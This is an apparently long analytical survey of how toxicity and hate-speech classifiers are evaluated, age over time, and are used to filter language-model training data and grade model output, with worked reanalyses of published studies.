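Their argument starts from the usual 5% significance level, at which a test has a 5% chance of finding a relationship where none exists. For k independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for ten tests and over 99% for 100. A researcher who runs 100 tests is expected to correct for this. If 100 researchers each run one test on the same public data, they usually make no correction, although the chance of at least one false finding is just as high.

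Thompson and colleagues showed the effect on a brain-imaging dataset. They tested 182 measures of behaviour against the thickness of 68 brain regions, for 12,376 tests in all. When they corrected for all the tests together, two findings were significant. When they treated each behaviour as a separate study, 30 or 44 were significant, depending on the correction used within each study. One remedy they propose is to make the threshold stricter with each reuse, so that the i-th test needs a p-value below 0.05 / i, or 0.0005 for the hundredth test.

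This argument applies only partly to classifier leaderboards, where people compare scores instead of testing whether an effect exists. The equivalent mistake is to confuse the luckiest model with the best one. If 1,000 models were all truly 90% accurate and made independent errors, the top one would score about 91% by luck on a test set of 10,000 posts, and about 94% on a set of 500. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so luck matters less for them. It might still explain a gap as small as the 0.22 points between Detoxify and the best entry in the 2018 competition, but it would not make a bad classifier look good.

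Evidence from machine learning is also fairly reassuring. Thompson and colleagues cite work on competitions with hidden test data that found little overfitting in general, though more on small datasets. *OpenML*, a 2025 review of research using the machine-learning platform of the same name, says repeated reuse could cause overfitting but reports no known documented case. Overfitting is a greater concern for abuse datasets with only a few hundred examples of some class.

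Leakage of test data into training data is probably the more serious problem. *OpenML* notes that large models can memorize public datasets, and a model trained on the test posts and their labels may score well without being able to recognize similar abuse. The same may be true of guard models whose test prompts have leaked. Older classifiers have an advantage, because a model whose weights date from 2021 cannot have memorized posts written in 2026. A new test set therefore measures them fairly, if someone can still afford to collect one.

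### Illegal images in the NudeNet dataset

Some data should disappear. In October 2025 a Canadian charity announced that it had found images of child sexual abuse in the NudeNet dataset, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. The dataset was mainly used to train a classifier that detects nudity, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*.

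The charity, called the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, searched the dataset using image matching and manual review, and reported the results in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. It found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The search did not look for previously unknown abuse images, so the true number could be higher.

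The dataset had been available on Academic Torrents since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The Centre examined 50 of these works more closely and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier. Most of the researchers would therefore have had no reason to open the dataset.

After the Centre sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available from Academic Torrents. The removal does not affect classifiers already trained or copies of the dataset already downloaded. The Centre's recommendations cover checking datasets, reporting illegal content, ethics review and new laws, but not withdrawing or retraining existing models.

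Retraining on a cleaned dataset would probably make little difference to accuracy, since the identified images are about 0.1% of the total. But it would give users a model that does not depend on abuse images, which matters to victims regardless of accuracy. Auditing the existing classifier is harder, because examining exactly what it learned from would require the original collection, including images that are illegal to possess.

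## Measuring how text classifiers age as slang and norms change, 2020 to 2026

To measure how much accuracy a classifier loses with age, researchers train one on older posts and test it on newer ones. Since 2020 they have done this with posts in five languages. Models trained only on older posts scored lower than models also trained on posts from the test period, by between almost nothing and 17 points of F1 on a 100-point scale. The largest gap comes from a dataset in which many of the later posts are about one television show. The best-known decline, in Italian tweets, is larger but mostly reflects a fall in the share of hateful posts.

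### Training on the past and testing on the future

Developers usually test a classifier on a random sample held back from its training data. The model has therefore been trained on posts from the same weeks and about the same events as the test posts, an advantage it won't have once people start using it. Training on the earliest posts and testing on the latest, called a chronological split, is closer to how people use a published model.

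A low score on the later posts doesn't prove that the model has aged. Those posts might be harder for any model, or fewer of them might be harmful, which lowers precision on its own. A good experiment therefore also trains a second model on the same number of posts, including some from the test period. When both models are tested on the same posts, the difference in their performance measures what the first model lost by not training on recent examples.

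*Mind the Gap* (2021) tested general language models on text written after their training data. It measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word. Predictions got worse fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sports than for lifestyle topics. Online abuse often follows political news, so abuse classifiers might age quickly too.

### Italian tweets about immigrants

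*Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment of this kind on hate speech. The motivation came from Contro l'odio ("Against Hate"), a website that tracks hate speech against immigrants on Italian Twitter. From 2018, the site classified each day's tweets with a model trained on tweets from 2017.

The team trained two models on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017: a support vector machine (SVM), an older and simpler classifier that the website also used, and AlBERTo, a version of BERT for Italian tweets. They tested both on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those six months, F1 on the hateful class fell by 0.23 for AlBERTo and 0.28 for the SVM.

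However, the share of test tweets that annotators labelled hateful fell too, from 32.5% to 8.6%. Both models found a larger share of the hateful tweets in February than in September, with AlBERTo's recall rising from 54% to 71%. Its precision fell from 60% to 22%, as expected when hateful tweets become rarer.

The table's last column, which does not appear in the paper, is calculated by applying each model's September recall and false-positive rate to February's share of hateful tweets.

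| Model | F1, September 2018 | F1, February 2019 | February F1 if only the hateful share had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlBERTo | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| SVM | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The falling share of hateful tweets is enough to explain the whole decline. Florio and colleagues acknowledge that it probably lowered the last two months' scores. They suspect that the annotators became less consistent because the annotation guidelines used examples from earlier years. The decline still matters to the model's users, since nearly four in five of AlBERTo's flags were wrong by February. However, teaching the model new slang would not have reversed the fall in the share of hateful tweets.

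Their next comparison is better evidence of ageing. For each month from October, they trained new models on all the Contro l'odio tweets since September and tested them on the same tweets as the old models. In October, the new AlBERTo was trained on only about 2,000 recent tweets, and its macro F1 was 0.5 points higher than the old one's. The gap grew to 5 points in November and 9 in February. For the SVM, it grew from 1 point to 11.

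The share of hateful tweets can't explain these gaps, because the old and new models scored the same tweets. Tweet length might explain some of them. Twitter's API had cut off the older training tweets at 140 characters, while the newer training tweets and the test tweets were complete. The older training tweets averaged 24 words, and the test tweets averaged 38.

Florio and colleagues advise training AlBERTo on tweets no more than about six months older than the test tweets. Their evidence for this limit is thin, because their recent tweets were at most five months old and the rest were well over a year old.

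Some words were much more common in each test month than in the old training data. In January 2019 these words were about Sea-Watch, a charity whose rescue ship the Italian government would not let into port. In November and December many were about the Global Compact for Migration. Most topics lasted only a month, so the models were probably missing information about the news more than about new insults.

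### German comments and the pandemic

The German study behind the first section's examples of changing norms used a larger dataset, which covered a sudden change in the news. Justen and colleagues obtained 256,173 comments that readers had submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. The newspaper's moderators had rejected 16,850 of them.

The researchers trained one model on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole 20 months. They tested both models on the same comments from the last eight months. Overall, the first model had an F1 of 0.590 and the second 0.632, but the gap varied a great deal from month to month.

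| Test month | Trained on the whole period | Trained on the first year only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

In January the older model was 1 point behind. Then Covid-19 reached Germany, and by March the model was 12 points behind. The word "corona" appears 3,019 times in the comments from March and April 2020 but was not in the older model's training data. A publisher that tested its classifier in January and planned to test it again a year later would have missed the drop.

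The mixed model's score also fell between November and June, by 12 points compared with 18 for the older model. Only a third of its training comments came from the test months, so it was also trained on relatively few comments about the pandemic. The later comments may also have been harder to judge, or moderators may have rejected a different share of them. The gap between the two models' scores each month is therefore a safer measure of ageing than either model's own decline, though it probably understates ageing slightly.

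Justen and colleagues also divided the comments into five blocks of four months, trained a model on each block, and tested it on the others. Models lost up to 31 points of F1 on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that models do better on earlier comments because new stories build on old ones and keep their vocabulary. If they are right, a model trained on recent comments should also work on archived ones.

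### Losses depend on how researchers found the posts

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared random and chronological splits on five datasets in four languages. They kept the share of abusive posts the same in training and testing, so a change in that share can't explain their results. The table gives macro F1 on a 100-point scale, for RoBERTa on the English datasets and BERT models on the others.

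| Dataset | Time span | Random split | Chronological split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, English | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Sanguinetti and others, Italian | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Pereira-Kohatsu and others, Spanish | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Jiang and others, Chinese | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| Founta and others, English | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

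The Chinese dataset covers by far the longest period, yet the model lost less than 1 point on it. The model found more of the abuse in the later Chinese posts, with recall rising from 64% to 75%. Jiang and others had searched for sexist posts using general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", which stayed in use throughout the period.

Waseem and Hovy's search terms included "#mkr", the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. Many of the later abusive tweets in their dataset insult two contestants, Kat and Andre, who barely appeared in the model's training data. The model tended to miss insults that named the contestants but contained no word for women, such as a tweet calling Kat "such a horrible person". A better model, already trained on 11 other abuse datasets, found 40% of the later abusive tweets, compared with 84% when the data was split at random.

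Jin and colleagues then removed words tied to particular topics, mostly names and hashtags from the show, which cut the better model's loss from 12.9 points to 9.9. Those words therefore account for about a quarter of the loss, and some of the rest may come from topics their method did not remove. The researchers attribute most of the loss in their datasets to changes of topic.

The random and chronological splits use different test posts, which could differ in difficulty, but one result suggests that the later tweets were not harder. The researchers gave the same test sets to OpenAssistant, a general chatbot model that they had not trained on this dataset. It scored 7 points higher on the later tweets than on the random sample, perhaps because more of the later tweets contained swear words.

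*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tested ten models on hate speech detection and other tasks. When their training data excluded the test period, the models lost an average of 4.5 percentage points of accuracy on hate speech. They lost 0.8 points on identifying a tweet's topic and none on judging whether its sentiment was positive or negative. The loss on hate speech was smaller but did not disappear when the training sets with and without data from the test period had the same share of hateful examples.

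This result is less independent of the previous one than it appears, because both use Waseem and Hovy's hate speech data. The training tweets end on 3 March 2015 and the test tweets cover the next 11 days, when the cooking show was on air. English can't have changed much in that time. The labels are also questionable, since one of the tweets labelled hateful is "Zebra undies #MKR chic in pink dress."

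All ten language models had been trained on unlabelled text that included the test period, and they still lost accuracy on hate speech. On three other tasks, Ushio and Camacho-Collados could compare models trained with and without text from the test period, and found no consistent benefit from including it. Rebuilding a classifier on a newer language model may therefore do little without newly labelled posts.

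### Youth slang and coded insults

A change of topic often brings in words that were not in a classifier's training data. Coded language can be harder to detect because the words are familiar. If people start using an ordinary word as an insult, an old classifier's training data will contain many harmless uses of it.

In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 Generation Alpha expressions from games, social media and videos. They define Generation Alpha as people born between 2010 and 2024. They asked 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models what the expressions meant, how their meanings varied between platforms, and whether they could be harmful.

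| Group or model | Meaning | Platform differences | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models recognized possible harm about as often as the moderators did, but missed expressions such as "is it acoustic", a taunt that plays on "autistic", and "let him cook", which can praise a skilled player or mock a bad one. A classifier given only the words "let him cook" can't distinguish the two meanings, however recent its training data.

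The gap between young people and everyone else partly results from the study's design, because young people validated the answers that counted as correct. Mehta and Giunchiglia also tested whether models could explain a phrase, which is a different task from flagging a post that contains it. They tested only once, so their results cannot show a decline, and the models they used are now several generations old. The clearest sign that new slang is harder is that the parents in the study understood only 31% of expressions less than three months old.

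*HALTT*, published by Franzese, Benamara and colleagues in November 2026, lists words that have gained a hateful meaning while keeping a harmless one. It contains 19 English words, including "snowflake", "ratchet", "curry" and "karen", with 73 neutral and 44 derogatory definitions.

The team started with 21,263 entries from nine word lists, including Hatebase. They kept words that had both a neutral and an offensive definition in Wiktionary and appeared in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 as well as in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then cut the list to 522 using a language model that was given the definitions but not the words.

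Two Gemini models then judged which of these words were hateful, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once in the role of a modern one. Words labeled differently in the two roles became candidates. Repeated runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20%. The team pooled ten runs for each model, kept the 23 words that both models had found, and removed four by hand. Five of the final 19 were words the team had chosen in advance to check the method.

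Franzese and colleagues suggest using the list to check whether moderation systems flag harmless uses, such as a recipe for curry, and whether they catch the newer insults, but they did not test any classifier on it. The list is better suited to the first purpose. "Swine" and "wench" were insults long before anyone built a classifier, so there is little reason to expect a model from 2020 to miss them. The list also contains no reclaimed slurs, whose meaning has shifted away from insult.

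The Italian result has spread widely. The paper also cites that study, by Florio and colleagues, as evidence of sharp degradation over time, but does not mention that the share of hateful tweets had fallen by almost three-quarters.

### Twenty models on six years of Reddit posts

Most of the experiments above used models that the researchers had trained themselves. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 existing models to see whether those that score best on static benchmarks, which are test sets that nobody updates, also cope best with changing language. The 20 included GPT-4o, the Perspective API and four open classifiers, RoBERTa-dyna-r1 to r4. Each RoBERTa-dyna model comes from a further round of training on posts that people wrote to fool the current model.

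Their first test used English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, drawn from a Singaporean dataset. They computed macro F1 for each year and called the average of the six scores time-sensitive macro F1.

The second test used 341 pairs of sentences in which one sentence replaces an older word with one that was new between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". The replacement should not affect whether the sentence is hateful, so a model should give both sentences the same label. The researchers measured how often the label changed, and how often a model that had followed instructions on the original sentence failed to do so on the new one. GPT-4o had no failures on the second measure, which does not apply to Perspective or RoBERTa-dyna.

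| Model | Time-sensitive macro F1, Reddit | Pairs with a changed label | Macro F1, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-dyna-r1 | 0.60 | 3.5% | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa-dyna-r2 | 0.55 | 5.9% | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa-dyna-r3 | 0.56 | 5.0% | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa-dyna-r4 | 0.59 | 6.5% | 0.57 |
| Perspective | 0.63 | 2.9% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 9.4% | 0.66 |

GPT-4o had the best score of all 20 models on the Reddit posts, but it changed its label more often than Perspective or any of the RoBERTa-dyna models. Extra rounds of training did not help RoBERTa-dyna, since the first version did best on both tests.

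### Does the Reddit test show a decline?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues report that between 2017 and 2022, most models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognizing harmless ones. They suggest that the models rely on older associations between words and miss newer ones, such as the use of "gammon", a kind of ham, as a political insult in Britain. A falling share of hateful posts would produce the same pattern.

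The paper doesn't give that share for each year, but its scores make it possible to work it out. The following calculation is not in the paper. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, has an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year, which means that it never flagged one correctly. If it called every post harmless, its recall on harmless posts was 100% and its precision was simply the harmless share, n. Its F1 on harmless posts was then:

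F1 = 2n / (1 + n), so n = F1 / (2 − F1)

The F1 score on harmless text rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022, which implies that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. The hateful share was 38% in 2018 and 33% in 2019, so most of the fall came early. These figures are approximate because the researchers discarded answers that did not follow their instructions. The score of mT0-small, another model that flagged nothing correctly in 2022, implies a hateful share of 30% for that year.

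A classifier with a constant 80% recall and 30% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 0.76 on hateful posts when they make up 50% of the data, and 0.63 when they make up 29%. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.60, so the changing share of hateful posts explains about four-fifths of its decline.

Each model's recall and false-positive rate follow from its two F1 scores and the known hateful share. The table gives these estimates for 2017 and 2022. The "expected" column shows what F1 would have been in 2022 if the model's error rates had not changed since 2017.

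| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 | Expected, 2022 | Actual, 2022 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 80% to 81% | 30% to 36% |
| mT0-large | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 48% to 49% | 43% to 44% |
| Perspective | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 35% to 34% | 7% to 8% |
| RoBERTa-dyna-r1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 27% to 23% | 0% to 7% |
| RoBERTa-dyna-r2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 25% to 35% | 12% to 20% |
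| RoBERTa-dyna-r3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 22% to 26% | 5% to 11% |
| RoBERTa-dyna-r4 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 37% to 30% | 8% to 14% |

mT0-large is the paper's example of decline, but its error rates barely changed. Of the four RoBERTa-dyna models, two did clearly worse than expected and two did slightly better. Ageing would probably have affected all four in the same direction, because they are closely related.

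The false-positive rates rise for every model in the table, but the 2017 figures are unreliable. That year's scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts, half of them harmless. All the models classified the same 60 or so harmless posts, so an easy sample would have lowered all their false-positive rates. GPT-4o's rate was already about 36% in 2018 and showed no clear trend after that.

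GPT-4o is also a poor choice for detecting staleness because its training data runs to October 2023, later than any of the posts. If it is less accurate on posts from 2022, outdated knowledge is very unlikely to be the cause.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint gave every sentence the same label, and by the same formula, its score implies that only about 6% of the sentences, or roughly 20 of the 341, were hateful. Many of the new words, like "long covid", are not insults. The sentence pairs therefore mostly test whether an unfamiliar harmless word changes a model's answer, and provide little evidence about new slurs.

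Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks do not reliably predict performance on changing language. They ranked the 20 models on four static benchmarks and compared these rankings with those from their own two tests. Seven of the eight correlations are negative, ranging from −0.07 to −0.31, and the other is 0.19. But all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the data is also compatible with no relationship or a weak positive one. The static benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.36 on average, and with only 20 models, even a single correlation of that size would have an interval that just includes zero.

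Time-sensitive macro F1 is an average over six years, so a model can score well while getting steadily worse. A model's rank on this measure reflects how well it handles Reddit posts from Singapore, so if static benchmarks predict that rank poorly, differences in region, platform or the definition of hate could be the reason.

### Time, topic, prevalence and norms

In the Italian tweets and the Singaporean Reddit posts, a falling share of hateful posts accounts for most or all of the decline in F1. Classifiers trained on older data still do worse in comparisons that control for this. In the Italian and German experiments, the loss was usually between 1 and 12 points within about three years of the training posts. That is enough to matter to a moderator, but much less than the 23 and 28 points that made the Italian study well known.

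Most of the remaining loss probably comes from new topics. It rose sharply with the pandemic and the cooking show, but was under 1 point over eight years of Chinese posts about gender. No experiment here isolates the effect of new insults slowly replacing old ones, and few test a model over more than two years. The results therefore can't be extended to a classifier whose training comments are eight or ten years old. Its losses may have levelled off or grown with every major news story since.

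Changing norms are even harder to measure, because the labels usually come from one project with one set of guidelines. Florio and colleagues had annotators label the tweets from 2018 and 2019 under the same guidelines as earlier ones. If Italians had become more or less tolerant of some expression in between, the labeling was not designed to detect it. At the German newspaper, moderators judged each comment when it arrived, so a change in their standards would show up as lost accuracy. But Justen and colleagues had no way to separate such a change from a change in what readers wrote. That would require today's moderators to judge the old comments again.

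## Toxicity classifiers become filters and graders for language models, 2020 to 2026

A toxicity classifier built for comment sections can score any text, including web pages and the output of language models. From about 2020, AI developers and researchers used such classifiers to remove toxic text from language models' training data and to grade the trained models' output. Both uses were out of domain, because the classifiers had been trained on people's comments. The usual grader was Jigsaw's Perspective API, a closed service. Jigsaw retrained it without always telling users, and will shut it down on 31 December 2026.

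### Score, threshold, drop

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. People can't read that much, so a program filters the text. It splits the collection into documents or sentences, scores each one and deletes those that score above a threshold. A word list is a crude version of the same method.

Commenters can complain when a moderator wrongly removes their comment, but probably nobody notices when a filter wrongly removes a web page from a training dataset. Every model trained on that dataset is then trained without the page.

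*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) lists the known filters applied to the training data of 17 prominent language models. Only four models had a toxicity filter. Google's LaMDA used a classifier, and the other three used simpler rules. The true number may be higher, since many developers say little about their data.

### The word list behind C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a cleaned copy of web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train its T5 model. The cleaning removed every page containing any word from the list of "dirty, naughty" words that Shutterstock uses to filter its search suggestions. That list includes "sex", which a company might reasonably keep out of search suggestions but which also appears in medical articles and court rulings.

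In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without the word list to see what the list had removed. The list had cut the number of pages by 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the amount of text by 21%. The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long on average as those kept, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

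Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a hand-checked sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, so removing them was a mistake. The rest were pages the creators intended to remove.

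The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect classifier was trained on tweets, so it may have mislabeled some informal or profane pages as African American English. Even so, the gap is large, and Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter web text.

### Filtering C4 with Perspective

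*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at Google's DeepMind, 2021) tested filtering with a classifier instead of a word list. The team scored C4's documents with Perspective, made three filtered versions by removing documents that scored above different thresholds, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on each version. Each model generated 25 short passages for every prompt. The last three columns give the chance that Perspective scored at least one of the 25 above 0.5.

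| Documents removed | Documents kept | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

Filtering clearly lowered the scores, but the thresholds were very low. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or higher, so Perspective had rated nearly everything the strictest filter removed as probably harmless.

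The model trained on the remaining 22% predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was 34.9%, compared with 50.1% for the unfiltered model. Less training text may explain part of this loss, although Welbl and colleagues saw no sign that the model had memorized its smaller dataset. Toxic language was affected more, with prediction error rising by 7% on the least toxic documents and 34% on the most toxic ones.

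The researchers also had people rate the models' output, and these ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so filtering did make the models less toxic. But after the strongest treatments, people judged most passages that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Prior probability shift would have this effect, because toxic passages had become rarer. Among the strictest model's passages with a score above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

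### Losses for dialects and minorities

Filtering raised the models' prediction error on all the text that Welbl and colleagues tested. The error rose more on sentences about actresses than about actors, more on sentences about ethnic minorities than about European Americans, and more on tweets in African American English than on White-aligned tweets.

Perspective also exaggerated how toxic the strictly filtered model was when it continued tweets in African American English. By Perspective's scores, the model produced at least one toxic passage for 22% of these tweets and 14% of the White-aligned ones. People who rated 100 passages for each dialect gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

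In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar losses with other methods. They made GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, less toxic in four ways, including further training on harmless comments and using a classifier to steer its choice of words. All four relied on labelled comments from Jigsaw's 2019 competition.

To isolate the effect of dialect, the researchers compared harmless tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. The ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased the strength of a steering method called GeDi. Another steering method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Crowd-workers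 found that the treated models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace these losses to the labelled comments. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions the minorities it targets. A classifier can therefore score well on such data by treating the dialect, or a word like "Muslim", as a sign of toxicity.

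Hartmann and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' paper as evidence that filtering with Perspective removes minority speech from training data. However, Xu and colleagues modified an existing model and did not filter its original training text. Welbl and colleagues' results are more direct evidence of the effects of filtering.

### Does filtering make a better model?

Longpre and colleagues tested milder filters than DeepMind's. They used Perspective to remove documents from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared them on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity.

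| Documents removed | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic text, below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The stricter filters reduced toxic output, but also made the models worse at answering questions and at recognizing toxicity after further training. The inverse filter in the last row, which removes the least toxic documents, produced the models that recognized toxicity best. A language model trained on heavily filtered text may therefore be a worse base for a new safety classifier.

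Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have done worse because they had less text. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a separate filter for low-quality text kept only 73% of C4 and still raised the question-answering score by 1.2%. Another reason may be that toxicity filters remove good writing, since classifiers trained on comments have few novels in their training data. In the Pile, another large text collection, the books had more profane and sexual content than average but also scored highly for quality.

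By contrast, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) used two small classifiers to filter the web pages in Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained both on the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's first competition, one to detect hate and the other to detect sexual or obscene content. They ran both on every sentence and deleted those that scored above a threshold.

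Soldaini and colleagues compared a threshold of 0.4, which removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, with one of 0.0004, which removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on standard tests. They still chose 0.4 because the stricter filter would have left less text than they wanted.

The conflict with Longpre and colleagues' results may arise because deleting one sentence leaves the rest of a page, while a document filter discards the whole page. A threshold of 0.0004 also catches so much that it may work partly as a filter for messy text.

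Dolma's pages come from web crawls between 2020 and 2023, but the classifiers in its filter were trained on comments from before 2018, so they had no labelled examples of insults coined in between. Forum users can report abuse that a stale classifier misses, but a training collection has no users to do this.

More recently, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether developers should remove toxic text at all. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they trained models on C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, up to a quarter of the data. More 4chan text made the untreated models more toxic, but also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which the researchers could suppress during generation. After suppressing it, they found that models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none, though the benefit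 reversed when the share was too high.

These models had only about a billion parameters, and anyone who downloads such a model can leave out the treatment. Filtering is still the safer choice for a developer who publishes a model's weights without further training. The case for filtering is weaker for a chatbot that will go through extensive safety training anyway.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The prompts that DeepMind used came from the best-known test of toxic output. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, wanted to know how often a language model writes something toxic when it continues an ordinary sentence. They built and ran the test in four steps:

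1. They scored sentences from a large collection of web text with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1.
2. They cut each sentence in half and scored the halves separately. The first half became the prompt, and they called it toxic if its score was above 0.5. This gave 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 harmless ones.
3. A language model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long.
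4. Perspective scored the continuations.

The test has two main measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, had a toxicity probability of 87% on toxic prompts and 50% on harmless ones.

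If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, GPT-3 would reach the second figure with only 2.7% of its continuations being toxic, because the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 1 − 0.973^25, or about 50%. Sampling 25 continuations also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations at random, a model that never wrote anything toxic would have a toxicity probability of 22%. A false-positive rate of 0.7% could account for all of the 17% that DeepMind's strictest filter achieved on harmless prompts.

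When Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgment, they agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 passages by GPT-2, so Perspective seems to have been less reliable on the kind of text it was grading. Welbl and colleagues point to one likely cause, which is that a 20-token limit can cut a word short and leave a swear word, as when only the first three letters of "assessment" remain.

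Other developers soon adopted the test. Google used it to grade a large model in *GLaM* (2021), and Stanford University included it in HELM, a public comparison of language models.

### One tool as labeller, filter and grader

RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective to help choose its sentences, label its prompts and grade the models' answers. Researchers then used Perspective scores to train or filter models that they graded on the same test. Welbl and colleagues say they filtered training data with Perspective because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation". When they filtered the models' output instead, they used a separate classifier to limit the overlap between filter and grader.

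Using the same classifier to filter training data and grade the resulting model can hide both its false positives and its false negatives. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people and misses a newer slur. Filtering with it removes the harmless sentences from the training data but leaves the slur. A model trained on that data writes less about gay people and still uses the slur. When the same classifier grades this model, it finds fewer sentences to flag and misses the slur again, so the model's score improves. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this process amplifies a classifier's biases, because models that share them score better.

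The human ratings in the DeepMind study show that the improvement was partly real, but that lowering the score further eventually achieves little because most of the remaining flags are wrong. People can find this out only by reading the output or using a grader with different weaknesses. A second classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Open models can create the same problem. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on making language models less toxic, compares its method with a filter that replaces training examples scoring above 0.25 on Detoxify, and it also uses Detoxify to grade the results. The paper presents this as the best case for the filter, which gives the filter an advantage over the paper's own method, but the results don't show how the filter would do under an independent grader.

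### How Perspective became the standard

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it processed up to 500 million requests a day at its peak, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. It was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and Jigsaw published more about it than most companies do about their services. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM used Perspective, researchers had to use it too if they wanted to compare their results with earlier ones.

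Hartmann and colleagues searched three research databases and followed citations from datasets, and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective.

| Role of Perspective in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
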